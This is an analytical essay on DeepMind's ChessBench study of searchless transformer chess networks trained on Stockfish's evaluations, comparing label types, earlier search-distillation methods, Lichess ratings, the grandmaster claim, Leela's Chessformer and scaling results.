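When trained on the same games, the action-value network was 235 points stronger than the state-value network, but it had 29 times as many labels. The lead disappeared when both had the same number of labels, and the state-value network did slightly better on puzzles and on agreement with Stockfish. The action-value network stayed ahead only on tau, which makes sense because it learns from bad moves as well as good ones. The extra labels therefore explain its advantage over the state-value network, and they also account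 for about half of its 492-point lead over cloning.

Each training run in these tests processed about 5.1 billion examples. That is a little over three passes through the action-value dataset, but 93 passes through the smaller state-value or best-move dataset.

Scoring every legal move is therefore a good way to get more training data from a fixed set of games, but games are plentiful. Stockfish takes as long to compute one state-value as one action-value. At 53 new positions per game, 15.3 billion state-values would need about 290 million games, or a little over three months of play on Lichess at the June 2022 rate. A state-value network trained on that many positions might match the action-value network, or beat it because the positions would be far more varied. The test with 40 million labels suggests this, but it used the smallest network and a fraction of the data.

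Cloning stayed far behind in both tournaments. Its expected score against the state-value network was only about 18%, even though both networks were trained on the same number of labels. The comparison favours the other two networks in one respect, since they use about thirty evaluations per move and cloning uses one. A cloned network with 270 million weights would need about as much computation per move as an action-value network with 9 million, so comparing those two would be fairer to cloning if speed mattered.

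Ruoss and colleagues think cloning lags because its labels contain less information. Suppose Stockfish values three moves at 57%, 56% and 10%. The cloning label identifies only the first, and doesn't distinguish the second, which is nearly as good, from the third, which loses. Such near-ties are probably common, given how often Stockfish 17 disagreed with the labelled best moves.

The results fit this explanation. The cloned network agreed with Stockfish almost as often as the state-value network did (56.7% against 58.5%), yet it solved far fewer puzzles and was more than 250 Elo weaker. Its mistakes must have been worse on average, as one would expect from a loss that counts every wrong move the same.

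A fairer version of cloning would train on a probability for every legal move, with better moves getting higher probabilities. One way is to make each probability proportional to exp(Q/*T*), where *T* sets how quickly the probability falls as moves get worse. If *T* is 5 percentage points, the three moves above get about 55%, 45% and almost nothing. The label then shows that the first two moves are good and the third is not, and the network still needs only one evaluation to choose a move. AlphaZero's policy head already learns from a full distribution over moves, based on its search's visit counts. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution would close most of the gap, but they did not try it. Anyone who did would have to choose *T* carefully, because a very small value brings back the one-hot label and a large one gives substantial probability to blunders.

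## What distillation from search transfers

Ruoss and colleagues describe their work as distilling Stockfish, amortising planning and approximating an algorithm. All three descriptions fit the same training run, but they are different claims and need different evidence.

Distillation means training one system (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is Stockfish and the outputs are its win percentages. To judge a distillation, you compare the two systems' outputs on new positions, regardless of how each system produced them.

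Amortisation means spreading the computation used for earlier searches over every move the network plays. Stockfish has to search again at every move, whereas a trained network draws on searches run long before. The evidence for amortisation is a comparison of running times, so a fast network would meet the test even if it played weakly.

"Approximating an algorithm" can mean approximating its output, which is distillation, or the steps that produce that output. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers are "a powerful technique for general algorithm approximation". Their experiments measure outputs, so they support this conclusion only for outputs.

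### Labels record results, not steps

The training losses compare the network's output with a number or a move from Stockfish. They don't use the positions Stockfish searched, the depth it reached or the full line it rated best. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, even if one works through variations and the other recognises patterns.

In one endgame, White has a pawn on h5, three moves from promotion, and Black has only a king. White is to move, and White's king is too far away to matter. A search plays out six plies to find whether Black's king can capture the new queen. Chess players count instead. The king catches the pawn if it can reach h8 in as many moves as the pawn needs, so a king on e5 is in time and a king on d5 is one move too late. A network trained on search results could learn to make this comparison and would agree with the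 search without representing any future position. But if Black also had a pawn on f6, it would block the king's only three-move route from e5 to h8. A network that only counted moves would then wrongly predict that the king catches the pawn, while the search would still give the right result.

The ChessBench networks can't be repeating Stockfish's search step by step. Stockfish may visit 50,000 positions to produce a single label, and what it finds in earlier positions determines which later ones it can skip. The largest network has only 16 layers for its entire computation. It might still run a much smaller search, and researchers have had to look inside such networks to find out whether they do.

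In early experiments in training Leela, Monroe and colleagues found that students reached almost the same strength whether the teacher's search used a convolutional network or a transformer. They concluded that the teacher's strength matters far more than the kind of network its search uses.

### Earlier ways of learning from search

Training on search results is much older than ChessBench. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its evaluation function towards the value that a search gave two plies later. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009) explains why this helps. If a new evaluation function exactly matched the results of a four-ply search with the old one, a six-ply search with the new function would be as good as a ten-ply search with the old one. The engine still searches, but it gains four plies without extra computation per move.

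The TreeStrap algorithm treats every position in the search tree as a training example, whereas Samuel's method used one position per search. It was tested in Meep, a chess program whose evaluation was a weighted sum of 1,812 features. Meep started with random weights and learned by playing itself. Alpha-beta gives only an upper or lower limit for most positions, so TreeStrap corrects the evaluation only when it breaks a limit. If the search shows that a position is worth at most 30, training lowers an evaluation of 45 towards 30 but leaves an evaluation of 20 unchanged.

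TreeStrap with alpha-beta search reached 2157 Elo, on a scale where Meep with random weights had 250. Training on the root position alone, with the same kind of search, reached 1362. TreeStrap with full minimax, which gives exact values, reached 1807. Alpha-beta did better than full minimax, even though most of its labels were only bounds, because it searched deeper in the same time.

ChessBench keeps only one number from each search, though its searches visited about 770 trillion positions in all, at 50,000 per label. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) criticizes learning only from the root of the search tree, in general, for discarding most of the information behind the choice of move. TreeStrap's one-sided corrections would also have let Ruoss and colleagues use the upper bounds that alpha-beta gives for weaker moves, without a separate search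 for each. However, many positions in a search tree arise from absurd moves. An evaluation function used inside a search has to score these positions, but a searchless network rarely encounters them unless its own mistakes lead there.

Stockfish's evaluation network was also trained by distillation, but it is used with search at play time. According to Ruoss and colleagues, its training values came from an earlier version of Stockfish that relied on human chess heuristics. ChessBench's labels therefore come from searches that used a distilled evaluation function.

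*Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) removed the search at play time, as ChessBench did ten years later. The teacher was UCT, a form of MCTS, running inside an emulator of the Atari console. For most games it simulated 10,000 continuations of up to 300 steps before each action. This took seconds per action, and 800 plays of a single game took a few days. The student, a small convolutional network that took the last four screens as input, chose an action in a ten-thousandth of a second.

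One student learned by regression to predict the search's value for every action, and another learned by classification to predict only the action the search chose. For these scores, the teacher and both students took a random action 5% of the time.

| Game | Search teacher | Classification student | Regression student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 5,342 | 2,405 |
| Breakout | 406 | 175 | 143 |
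| Enduro | 788 | 558 | 566 |
| Pong | 21 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 18,850 | 11,574 | 12,755 |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 2,273 | 1,024 |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 672 | 441 |

Both students fell short of the teacher in every game. Classification did much better than regression in Beam Rider and Seaquest and was at most slightly worse in the others. A third version, trained partly on positions from the network's own play, improved on plain classification in four games. In ChessBench, by contrast, learning values beat learning the chosen move by at least 250 Elo.

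The games may explain the difference. An Atari action lasts about a fifteenth of a second and seldom changes the final score much, so the actions available in a situation have similar values, while values vary widely between situations. A network that minimises squared error will mostly learn the large differences between situations, which don't help it choose an action. In chess, one bad move can lose the game, so the differences between moves are large. ChessBench's value networks also predicted bins instead of a single number. Guo and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

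Seaquest provides a clear case of students inheriting a weakness from their teacher. The player earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but collecting six takes longer than the search could look ahead. The search therefore did not favor actions that rescued divers, and neither did the students. The chess equivalent is a sacrifice that a short Stockfish search undervalues.

In Expert Iteration, the method Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) describe in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, MCTS produces labels, a network learns from them, and the network then guides the next round of searches. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) argues for combining search with a network because a search finds strong moves in one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, while a network generalises.

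Anthony and colleagues used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. MCTS guided by their first trained network won 97% of its games against unguided MCTS, even though evaluating the network halved the speed of the search. Unguided MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The developers of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, arrived at the same loop independently.

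| Method | Search that makes the labels | Label | Search at play time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeStrap | Alpha-beta, self-play | Value or limit for each position in the tree | Yes |
| Stockfish's network | Alpha-beta | Value of a position | Yes |
| Atari students | UCT in the emulator | Value of each action, or the chosen action | No |
| Expert Iteration | MCTS, guided by the latest network | Share of visits per move | Yes |
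| AlphaZero and Leela | MCTS, guided by the latest network | Share of visits per move, and the game's result | Yes |
| ChessBench | Alpha-beta, once per legal move | Value of each move | No |

### Visit counts as labels

The policy labels in Expert Iteration and AlphaZero are each move's share of the search's visits, and *BRExIt* (2022) calls a network trained on them a distillation of previous MCTS searches. Stockfish's action-values estimate how good each move is, whereas visit shares depend on both how good the move is and the probability the policy head gave it before the search.

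The MCTS formula from the first section shows how much the suggestion can matter. Suppose three moves are worth 57%, 56% and 10%, or 0.14, 0.12 and −0.80 on the value head's scale. If the search makes 600 visits with *c* = 1, and we assume for simplicity that each move's average value stays fixed, the visits settle at roughly these numbers.

| Value of the move | Visits if the policy gives each move 1/3 | Visits if the policy gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 |
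|---|---|---|
| 57% | 393 | 206 |
| 56% | 200 | 392 |
| 10% | 7 | 2 |

If the policy is undecided, the visit counts rank the moves correctly. But if it favours the second move, that move gets most of the visits, because a difference of one percentage point in value is too small to outweigh the policy. The next network then learns to favour it too. This barely affects the quality of play here, but the label for a near-tie may reflect the previous network more than the position. Visit counts also give little information about bad moves. A move worth 10% and a move worth 2% would both get a few visits, while ChessBench gives each its own value. AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the policy at the root while generating training games, so that the search could find good moves the policy had missed.

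Near-ties between moves make visit labels unstable, as they do Stockfish's best-move labels. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) found that when the same network guided both searches, 600 visits and 10,000 visits led to the same move in only 72.4% of positions. Leela's training games, which Monroe and colleagues used, also came from searches of 600 positions per move.

Visit shares still contain more information than the chosen move alone. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the moves that MCTS chose in 100,000 Hex positions and another on the visit shares in the same positions. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger, presumably because its mistakes were less serious.

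This supports Ruoss and colleagues' suspicion that cloning Stockfish would work better with a full distribution over moves. But they expected it to close most of a gap of more than 250 Elo, and the gain in Hex was only 50. The gain in chess could be larger, because Hex is a different game and a distribution based on Stockfish's values would differ from one based on visits.

A policy label also reduces the computation the student needs to choose a move. Monroe and colleagues count 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move for their largest network, which chooses moves this way. The largest ChessBench network needs 427 billion because it scores each move separately.

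### How soon does the labelling pay for itself?

Ruoss and colleagues timed their networks and several engines on 1,000 opening positions. The network with 270 million weights took an average of 57.1 milliseconds to choose a move, and the oracle, which searches each legal move for 50 milliseconds, took 1,525.3. Each move by the network therefore saves 1.468 seconds. Labelling took about 766 million seconds, so the network has to play

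766,000,000 / 1.468 ≈ 520 million moves

before the time saved equals the time spent on labels. At 40 moves per game, that is 13 million games.

This number is close to the 530 million positions in the dataset because Stockfish does the same work to label a position as the oracle does to choose a move in it. The network therefore saves as much computation as the labelling used once it has chosen about as many moves as there are positions in the training set. With state-value labels alone, which need one search per position, this would take only about 18 million moves if the resulting network were equally fast, but that network would have far fewer labels to learn from.

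The estimate leaves out the computation used for training. It also counts a second on the TPU that ran the network as equal to a second on the much cheaper ordinary processors that run Stockfish.

The oracle also wastes time on bad moves, so it would be fairer to compare the network with a normal Stockfish search given just enough time to play as well. If that search needed 200 milliseconds per move, the network would save only 143 milliseconds per move and would have to play 5.4 billion moves to save as much time as the labelling took. If the search needed less than the network's 57 milliseconds, the network would never make up that time.

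Other engines in the same test make the saving look smaller still.

| Player | Average time per move (ms) |
|---|---|
| Leela, policy head only | 4.3 |
| ChessBench network, 9 million weights | 14.5 |
| ChessBench network, 270 million weights | 57.1 |
| Leela, MCTS with 400 simulations | 116.1 |
| Leela, value head only | 116.8 |
| AlphaZero, MCTS with 400 simulations | 293.1 |
| Stockfish oracle | 1,525.3 |

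Ruoss and colleagues describe searchless players as orders of magnitude faster than players that search. Leela's policy head was that much faster than the Stockfish oracle, but Leela with a full search took only about twice as long as the largest ChessBench network. The times also depend on how the test program was written. Leela's value head took as long as Leela's full search because the program evaluated the legal moves one at a time. Evaluating them together would have been much faster.

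### Small students inside a search

Braun's experiments give an idea of how much a small network learns from search. He trained a network with 6.3 million weights by AlphaZero's method, in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics cards. Its policy head learned from searches of 300 to 600 visits. The network reached about 1660 Elo on his scale when it played from the policy head alone, and about 2460 with a new search of 100 visits. Without a search, it lacked most of the benefit of the much longer searches it had learned from.

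Braun also tried to compress a network of this kind. He trained a student with 1.33 million weights to copy the move probabilities and predicted results of a larger network, using positions from games that the larger network had played without search. This is distillation from a network rather than from a search. He then had the two networks play each other, each guiding its own MCTS.

| Student's searches per move | Teacher's searches per move | Student's deficit (Elo) | Student's expected score |
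|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 176 | 27% |
| 58 | 25 | 38 | 44% |
| 250 | 250 | 258 | 18% |

In the second row, both players have the same computing time. The student is faster, so it can run more searches, and these make up for most of its weakness.

The student's deficit grew with longer search, from 176 Elo at 25 searches to 258 at 250, although a longer search might be expected to correct its errors. Braun explains that deeper search amplified the advantage of the better policy. The policy head directs the search at every position in the tree, so a student that often ranks the right reply too low will waste visits throughout the tree. The argument for TreeStrap is that matching a four-ply search adds four plies to every later search. This assumes an exact match, and small errors can do more damage inside a search than in a single choice of move.

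The exact figures may not carry over to other networks, because all the student's training positions had the same side to move and its teacher had trouble winning from winning positions. The gap also did not clearly grow for Braun's final student, which had 470,000 weights and learned from stored self-play data, including MCTS visits. That student was 417 Elo behind the full network at 10,000 searches and 378 behind at 100,000, but the margins of error are too wide to determine whether the gap changed.

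Another student had one-thirteenth as many weights as its teacher but could run only about three times as many searches in the same time, partly because managing the search tree takes time whatever the size of the network. Even with 186 searches to the teacher's 64, the student was 166 Elo weaker.

### Can a student beat its teacher?

Ruoss and colleagues doubt that a network trained on an oracle's labels will do much better than the oracle. A network that reproduced every label would play exactly as the oracle does, and most departures from the labels are mistakes.

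Some of the network's departures from its teacher's labels could be improvements, since training tends to average out random errors in the labels, though not systematic ones. Suppose each label is typically off by four percentage points at random, and the network in effect averages over 16 similar positions. The error would then fall to 4/√16, or one point. This could make the network stronger than its teacher only if the network's own errors were smaller than the errors it averages away.

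The evidence that a student can overtake the search it learned from is weak. When both took 5% of their actions at random, Guo and colleagues' classification student scored 11,574 on Q*bert, against 18,850 for the search. The student scored higher, at 19,890, only when it always took its preferred action. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues' network won 87 of 162 games against the MCTS that it had learned to imitate. If the two were equally strong, the network would still do at least that well about one time in five, so the match shows that it had caught up with the search, but not that it was better.

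Monroe and colleagues report that their 191-million-weight network surpassed the older, 100-million-weight network used to generate its training data. The labels came from the older network combined with a search, so beating that network alone doesn't show that the new one could beat it with search.

A student can overtake its original teacher when the process repeats. In Expert Iteration, later networks playing without search comfortably beat the search programs from earlier in training, because each round of searches used a better network and so produced better labels. In AlphaZero and Leela, the value heads also learn from game results, which can correct mistaken evaluations. ChessBench has a single round of labels, all from Stockfish.

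## How strong the networks are

In practice, Stockfish's labels limit how strong the ChessBench networks can get. To see how close the networks come to that limit, Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between them and several engines, had them play blitz (games with a few minutes per player) on Lichess, and tested them on the 10,000 puzzles.

### Tournament and puzzle results

Every player in the tournament played every other player 400 times. The first version of the study had seven players, which makes 21 pairings and 8,400 games. Ruoss and colleagues calculated the ratings with BayesElo, a program that estimates Elo ratings from game results. To fix the scale, they gave the largest network 2299, the rating it had earned against bots (accounts run by programs) on Lichess, so its tournament and bot ratings are not independent measurements.

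These are the results from the first version. A dash means that the player had no Lichess rating.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Puzzle accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, 9 million weights | 2007 | 2054 | 85.5 |
| ChessBench, 136 million weights | 2224 | 2156 | 92.1 |
| ChessBench, 270 million weights | 2299 | 2299 | 93.5 |
| AlphaZero, policy head only | 1620 | – | 61.0 |
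| AlphaZero, value head only | 1853 | – | 82.1 |
| AlphaZero, MCTS with 400 simulations | 2502 | – | 95.8 |
| Stockfish oracle | 2706 | 2713 | 99.1 |

The largest ChessBench network was far stronger than AlphaZero's network used without search, though AlphaZero's has only 27.6 million weights. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero was about 650 Elo points stronger than its value head alone and 203 points stronger than the ChessBench network, which would score about 24% against it at that difference.

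In the current version of the study, the oracle, the engine the networks learned from, has a tournament rating of 2711, which is 412 points higher than the largest network's. That network would therefore score about 8.5% against it. Braun's self-play network, rated on a separate scale, rose from about 1660 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

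The current version also reports a puzzle accuracy of 95.4% for the largest network, which failed about 460 puzzles, and 99.8% for the Stockfish oracle, which failed about 20. Part of the network's improvement since the first version probably comes from the switch to HL-Gauss targets. But the oracle's score also rose, from 99.1%, so a change in how Ruoss and colleagues scored the puzzles may have helped too.

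The Lichess ratings are the same in both versions, even though the training targets changed in between. The ratings probably come from the older networks, in which case the current networks may be somewhat stronger than these ratings indicate.

On puzzles, the largest network nearly matches AlphaZero with search, but in games it is about 200 rating points weaker. A puzzle lasts only a few moves and always has one move that is much better than the rest. A game requires dozens of good decisions, many between moves of nearly equal value, and a single blunder can lose it.

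### Why the human and bot ratings differ

Ruoss and colleagues also set the largest network's account to refuse games against bots. After 174 games against people, its rating was 2895. The same network's rating of 2299 came from 228 games, nearly all against bots. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2895 would score 97% against one rated 2299.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

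- People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, but bots play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish won games. (The account used Stockfish's help in some of these positions.)
- Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so people and bots form two nearly separate pools, and a rating from one may not mean the same in the other.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

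They did not measure how much each of these contributes, but there is good evidence that the pools differ. The oracle, which thinks for about 1.5 seconds per move, was rated only 2713 against bots. According to a regular Lichess player who joined an online discussion of the study, most grandmasters have blitz ratings of 2600 to 2800 there. Chess programs have been better than the best human players for decades, so Stockfish with that much time should be far stronger than a typical grandmaster. Its rating makes sense only if bot ratings are much lower than human ratings for the same strength. (The oracle played just 30 games on Lichess, but even an error of 100 or 200 points would not change this.)

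A network's rating can also vary a lot when it plays only bots. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran one of Leela's networks without search as a Lichess bot that played only other bots. On 28 October 2026, it was rated 2306 at bullet (one or two minutes per player), 2099 at blitz and 2237 at rapid (ten minutes or more), each with a margin of 45 points. Part of the difference must come from which bots play at each speed. The network does the same computation for each move however much time it has, so if its opponents only got better with more time, its rating should fall steadily from bullet to rapid, but it was lowest at blitz.

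Some evidence also supports the tactical explanation. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of at least National Master level to review the network's games. The reviewers found that it played aggressively and sacrificed often, and they traced most of its losses against bots to a single tactical blunder in each game, which the opponent refuted. In one game against a person, the network gave up a piece for an attack that Stockfish considered unsound. The opponent failed to find the accurate replies and blundered six moves later, whereas a strong engine would probably have kept the piece and won.

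The 600-point gap therefore probably comes partly from a difference between the two rating scales and partly from a real difference in how well the network does against people and against programs. Measuring each part would require opponents who play regularly in both pools.

### Is it grandmaster level?

The first version of the study was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, based on the 2895 rating. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned that claim.

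One objection was that Lichess ratings are on a different scale from those of FIDE, the International Chess Federation. A player needs a FIDE rating of 2500, among other requirements, to become a grandmaster. The post's guess was that Lichess ratings are 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings, and possibly more at the top, since Magnus Carlsen's peak Lichess rating is 500 points above his peak FIDE rating. Subtracting 300 points from the network's Lichess rating of 2895 leaves 2595, which is high enough for a grandmaster, but subtracting 500 leaves 2395, which is not, so the conversion can't settle whether the network plays at grandmaster level. Grandmasters' own blitz ratings on Lichess are a better comparison, and 2895 is high by that standard.

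The post also suggested that the bot rating of about 2300 could correspond to a FIDE rating of 2000. This estimate is much less convincing, because the conversion is for human ratings and the bot earned its rating almost entirely against programs.

A more serious objection is that the bot's human opponents may be unlike other players with the same ratings. Lichess does not pair bots with people through its normal matchmaking, so a person has to look up the bot and challenge it. Members of the DeepMind team replied in the comments that the bot had played everyone from beginners to grandmasters and had lost only 2 of 365 games.

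Such one-sided results give only a rough estimate of the bot's rating. If the bot won the other 363 games, the Elo formula puts it about 900 points above its average opponent. If ten of those games were draws, the figure falls to about 680. The estimate depends just as much on the average opponent's rating.

The DeepMind team also said that many opponents rated around 1500 were much stronger players using second accounts. If anything, this would make the bot's rating too low, because the bot would gain very few rating points for beating them.

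The strongest evidence in the reply was a 6–0 win against a grandmaster at blitz. A player of equal strength would have at most a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six games, so the result is good evidence that the bot was better at blitz than this grandmaster, unless the team picked the match out of several. The team did not give the opponent's name or the moves, explaining that strong players don't like to lose publicly and that there were legal obstacles. The author accepted the reply and added a note at the top of the post saying that the bot was as good as described.

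Another commenter asked the team to limit the claim to blitz, because a player that doesn't search doesn't play better when given more time. The largest network takes about 57 milliseconds per move, so it needs little more than two seconds for a game of 40 moves, whether the clock allows three minutes or two hours. A grandmaster with two hours can calculate variations that are impossible to check in blitz, and would refute more of the network's sacrifices. The blitz results therefore can't show grandmaster strength in the long games for which the title is mainly known, though this objection doesn't cast doubt on the results themselves.

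None of these searchless networks seems to have been evaluated at classical time controls (long games), according to Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. Outside Lichess, the only games against people they found were a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. They call the networks "master" strength and say that "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, the retitled current version of the ChessBench study, states in its limitations section that its grandmaster claim holds only against human opponents. The claim should also be limited to blitz games. With that limit it is reasonable, though it relies on an imprecise rating and an unpublished match.

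### Leela's claim to be first

The first version also described the largest network as the strongest chess engine without explicit search, to the best of its developers' knowledge. Leela Chess Zero's developers disagreed. In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), published two weeks after the DeepMind study, they tested their own networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated 2200 to 2800.

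They tested each network twice, once choosing moves by value and once by policy, and compared the results with the puzzle scores in DeepMind's chart.

The latest Leela networks did better than the 270-million-weight network in the value test. The newest one, BT4, solved more puzzles with its policy head alone than the ChessBench network solved by scoring every legal move. Leela's developers estimated that choosing moves by value typically scores about 150 Elo higher on puzzles than choosing by policy, though it is slower.

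The size of Leela's lead is uncertain because the two teams tested their networks differently. They used different sets of puzzles, and one set may have been easier. Leela's developers accepted any checkmate as a correct solution, whereas the first version of the DeepMind study required the listed moves. Leela's developers also tested only the "optimistic" policy head, one of several in BT4. Puzzle results alone would not prove that Leela's networks play better games.

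Games later supported the claim. Ruoss and colleagues added Leela to their comparison in the current version of their study, and they acknowledge that its networks achieve higher ratings than theirs without search. They must mean when Leela's networks choose moves by value, because the one they tested is rated 2292 with its policy head alone, almost the same as the largest ChessBench network's 2299. They did not test BT4, the newer network that had done so well on the puzzles.

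Leela's developers were right that the ChessBench network was not the strongest searchless player. However, Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a standard transformer, not designed specially for chess, could learn from Stockfish's values. Leela's success with a more specialised design does not weaken that result.

### Which Leela network did they test?

T82, the Leela network that Ruoss and colleagues tested, is a transformer, although they describe it as convolutional. In a convolutional network, the design AlphaZero used, each layer combines information from neighbouring squares.

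The installation notes for Google DeepMind's ChessBench code specify the file 768x15x24h-t82-swa-7464000. Sandmann and colleagues describe T82-768x15x24h as a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 768 numbers for each square. The same three numbers appear in the file's name, which suggests that the file contains a transformer, since a purely convolutional network has no attention heads.

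The mistake may come from Leela Chess Zero's download page, *Best Networks*, which lists T82 with 768 "filters" and 15 "blocks". These terms describe parts of a convolutional network, but the page also uses them for BT4, which is also a transformer. Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes the whole project as training a deep convolutional network, which was true of its early versions. Ruoss and colleagues also contradict themselves by calling Chessformer "another transformer-based" Leela design.

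T82 is a transformer, so labelling it convolutional makes convolutional networks look much stronger than they are. Monroe and colleagues tested a convolutional Leela network with 195 million weights. Its policy head was rated 2096, about 200 points below T82, which has roughly half as many weights. The comparison between ChessBench and T82 is between two transformers that differ in input, training data and many details of design.

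Sandmann and colleagues' tournament also suggests how repeatable these ratings are. They ran T82 with their own software and included the T82 player from the DeepMind study, with its rating fixed at 2292. Their copy was rated 2268, with a margin of 25 points, so the two ratings agree about as well as one could expect.

### Chessformer and newer results

Monroe and colleagues repeated the DeepMind evaluation with Leela's newer network, a Chessformer with 191 million weights. They played 200 games per pair instead of 400, used the same 10,000 puzzles and again set the largest ChessBench network's rating to 2299.

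| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo | Puzzle accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | Value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2 |
| Chessformer | Policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5 |
| ChessBench, 270 million weights | Value | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2 |
| ChessBench, 136 million weights | Value | 2257 ± 36 | 92.7 |
| Leela, convolutional | Value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5 |
| Leela, convolutional | Policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1 |
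| ChessBench, 9 million weights | Value | 2044 ± 42 | 86.2 |

With a single evaluation per move, Chessformer finished 75 Elo points ahead of the largest ChessBench network, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61%. The margins of error are wide enough that the true lead could be much smaller. When Chessformer chose moves by value, it led by 167 points, an expected score of 72%, which is well beyond the margins of error.

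Choosing a move by value requires generating the position after each legal move, and Ruoss and colleagues do not count this as playing without search. By their standard, Chessformer's rating without search is 2374 rather than 2466.

Chessformer's policy head won more games than the ChessBench network but solved slightly fewer puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues found a much more extreme case when they trained a copy of Chessformer on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a new set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it became 258 Elo weaker in games.

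Easy puzzles also raise the averages. The original Chessformer solved only 60.0% of puzzles rated 2400 or higher. An overall puzzle accuracy of 90% or more is therefore a poor guide to which of two networks plays better, and it doesn't show how often both fail on hard puzzles.

Chessformer's advantage over the older convolutional network is smaller when both are used with search. Monroe and colleagues found a difference of a little over 100 Elo in the full Leela engine, compared with 278 by policy and 298 by value without search. The search probably corrects some of the weaker network's mistakes, and strong engines also draw more of their games, which makes rating differences smaller. The full engine with Chessformer has beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments, including the final of the TCEC Cup 11, which the network alone could not do.

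The newest searchless results, from August 2026, are only slightly better. Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer further by having it play against itself without search. Their highest-rated version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo, which would put it at about 2391. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52%. They warn that some of the gain is probably luck, because this was the best of many versions, and that they trained each version only once.

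Even when it chooses moves by value, Chessformer is 245 points below the Stockfish oracle on this scale and would score about 20% against it.

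## The effect of data, size, depth and architecture

A searchless network might improve with more training data, more weights, more layers or an architecture better suited to chess. Ruoss and colleagues varied the first three, while Leela's developers worked mainly on the architecture.

### More data and more weights

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on positions from 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games, and tested them on 1,000 puzzles.

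| Games | Positions | Action-values | Action-values per weight, for 7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 592,000 | 17.4 million | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 5.7 million | 168 million | 24 |
| 1 million | 55.3 million | 1.6 billion | 229 |

On the smallest training set, networks with 7 million or more weights overfitted, meaning they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. No network overfitted on the two larger sets. Apart from the overfitted networks, larger networks had a lower loss on both training and test positions, and more data lowered the test loss at every size. Puzzle accuracy generally rose with network size and the amount of data.

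Repetition probably explains the overfitting. The study's other small tests processed about 5.1 billion examples per run. If these runs did too, a network trained on the smallest set went through it nearly 300 times, and one trained on the largest set did so only three times.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained similar networks with about 7 million weights. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 100,000 games raised the puzzle accuracy of their action-value network from 12.7% to 24.3%, and that of their network trained by cloning from 4.0% to 20.8%. The cloning network improved more, having had only 660,000 labels in the smaller set.

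On the full 10 million games, Ruoss and colleagues trained three sizes, and none of them overfitted.

| Weights | Layers | Numbers per token | Puzzle accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 8 | 256 | 88.9 |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 | 94.5 |
| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 | 95.4 |

The middle network is four times as wide as the smallest and fails half as many puzzles. The largest has twice as many layers as the middle one and fails about a sixth fewer puzzles. But it also has twice as many weights, so this comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

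### Do more layers help?

Depth could matter separately from size because each layer updates all its tokens at once. A step that depends on the result of another usually has to happen in a later layer, and search consists largely of such steps. To judge a rook sacrifice, a program has to work out the resulting position before looking for the best reply, and it has to value the replies before it can value the sacrifice. If a network needed one layer per ply to follow a line forwards and another per ply to bring the value back, eight layers would be enough for four plies, and 16 for eight. Widening the layers could let the network follow more lines at once, but it wouldn't increase the number of plies.

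Ruoss and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they compared networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of weights. They made the layers narrower as they added more. The first version of the study included four depths. The current version has different results for those four and adds a fifth.

| Layers | Puzzle accuracy, first version (%) | Puzzle accuracy, current version (%) |
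|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |
| 4 | 76.2 | 40.5 |
| 8 | 81.3 | 79.5 |
| 16 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| 32 | – | 79.5 |

The first version concluded that performance rises with depth and levels off at around 8 layers. The current figures fit that only loosely, because the 4-layer network did much worse than the 2-layer one. With 1,000 puzzles, a score can vary by two or three points depending on which puzzles happen to be chosen. That could explain the differences between 8, 16 and 32 layers, but not the 14-point drop from 2 layers to 4, or the 36-point gap between the two versions at 4 layers. Something probably went wrong in training, but a single run at each depth isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

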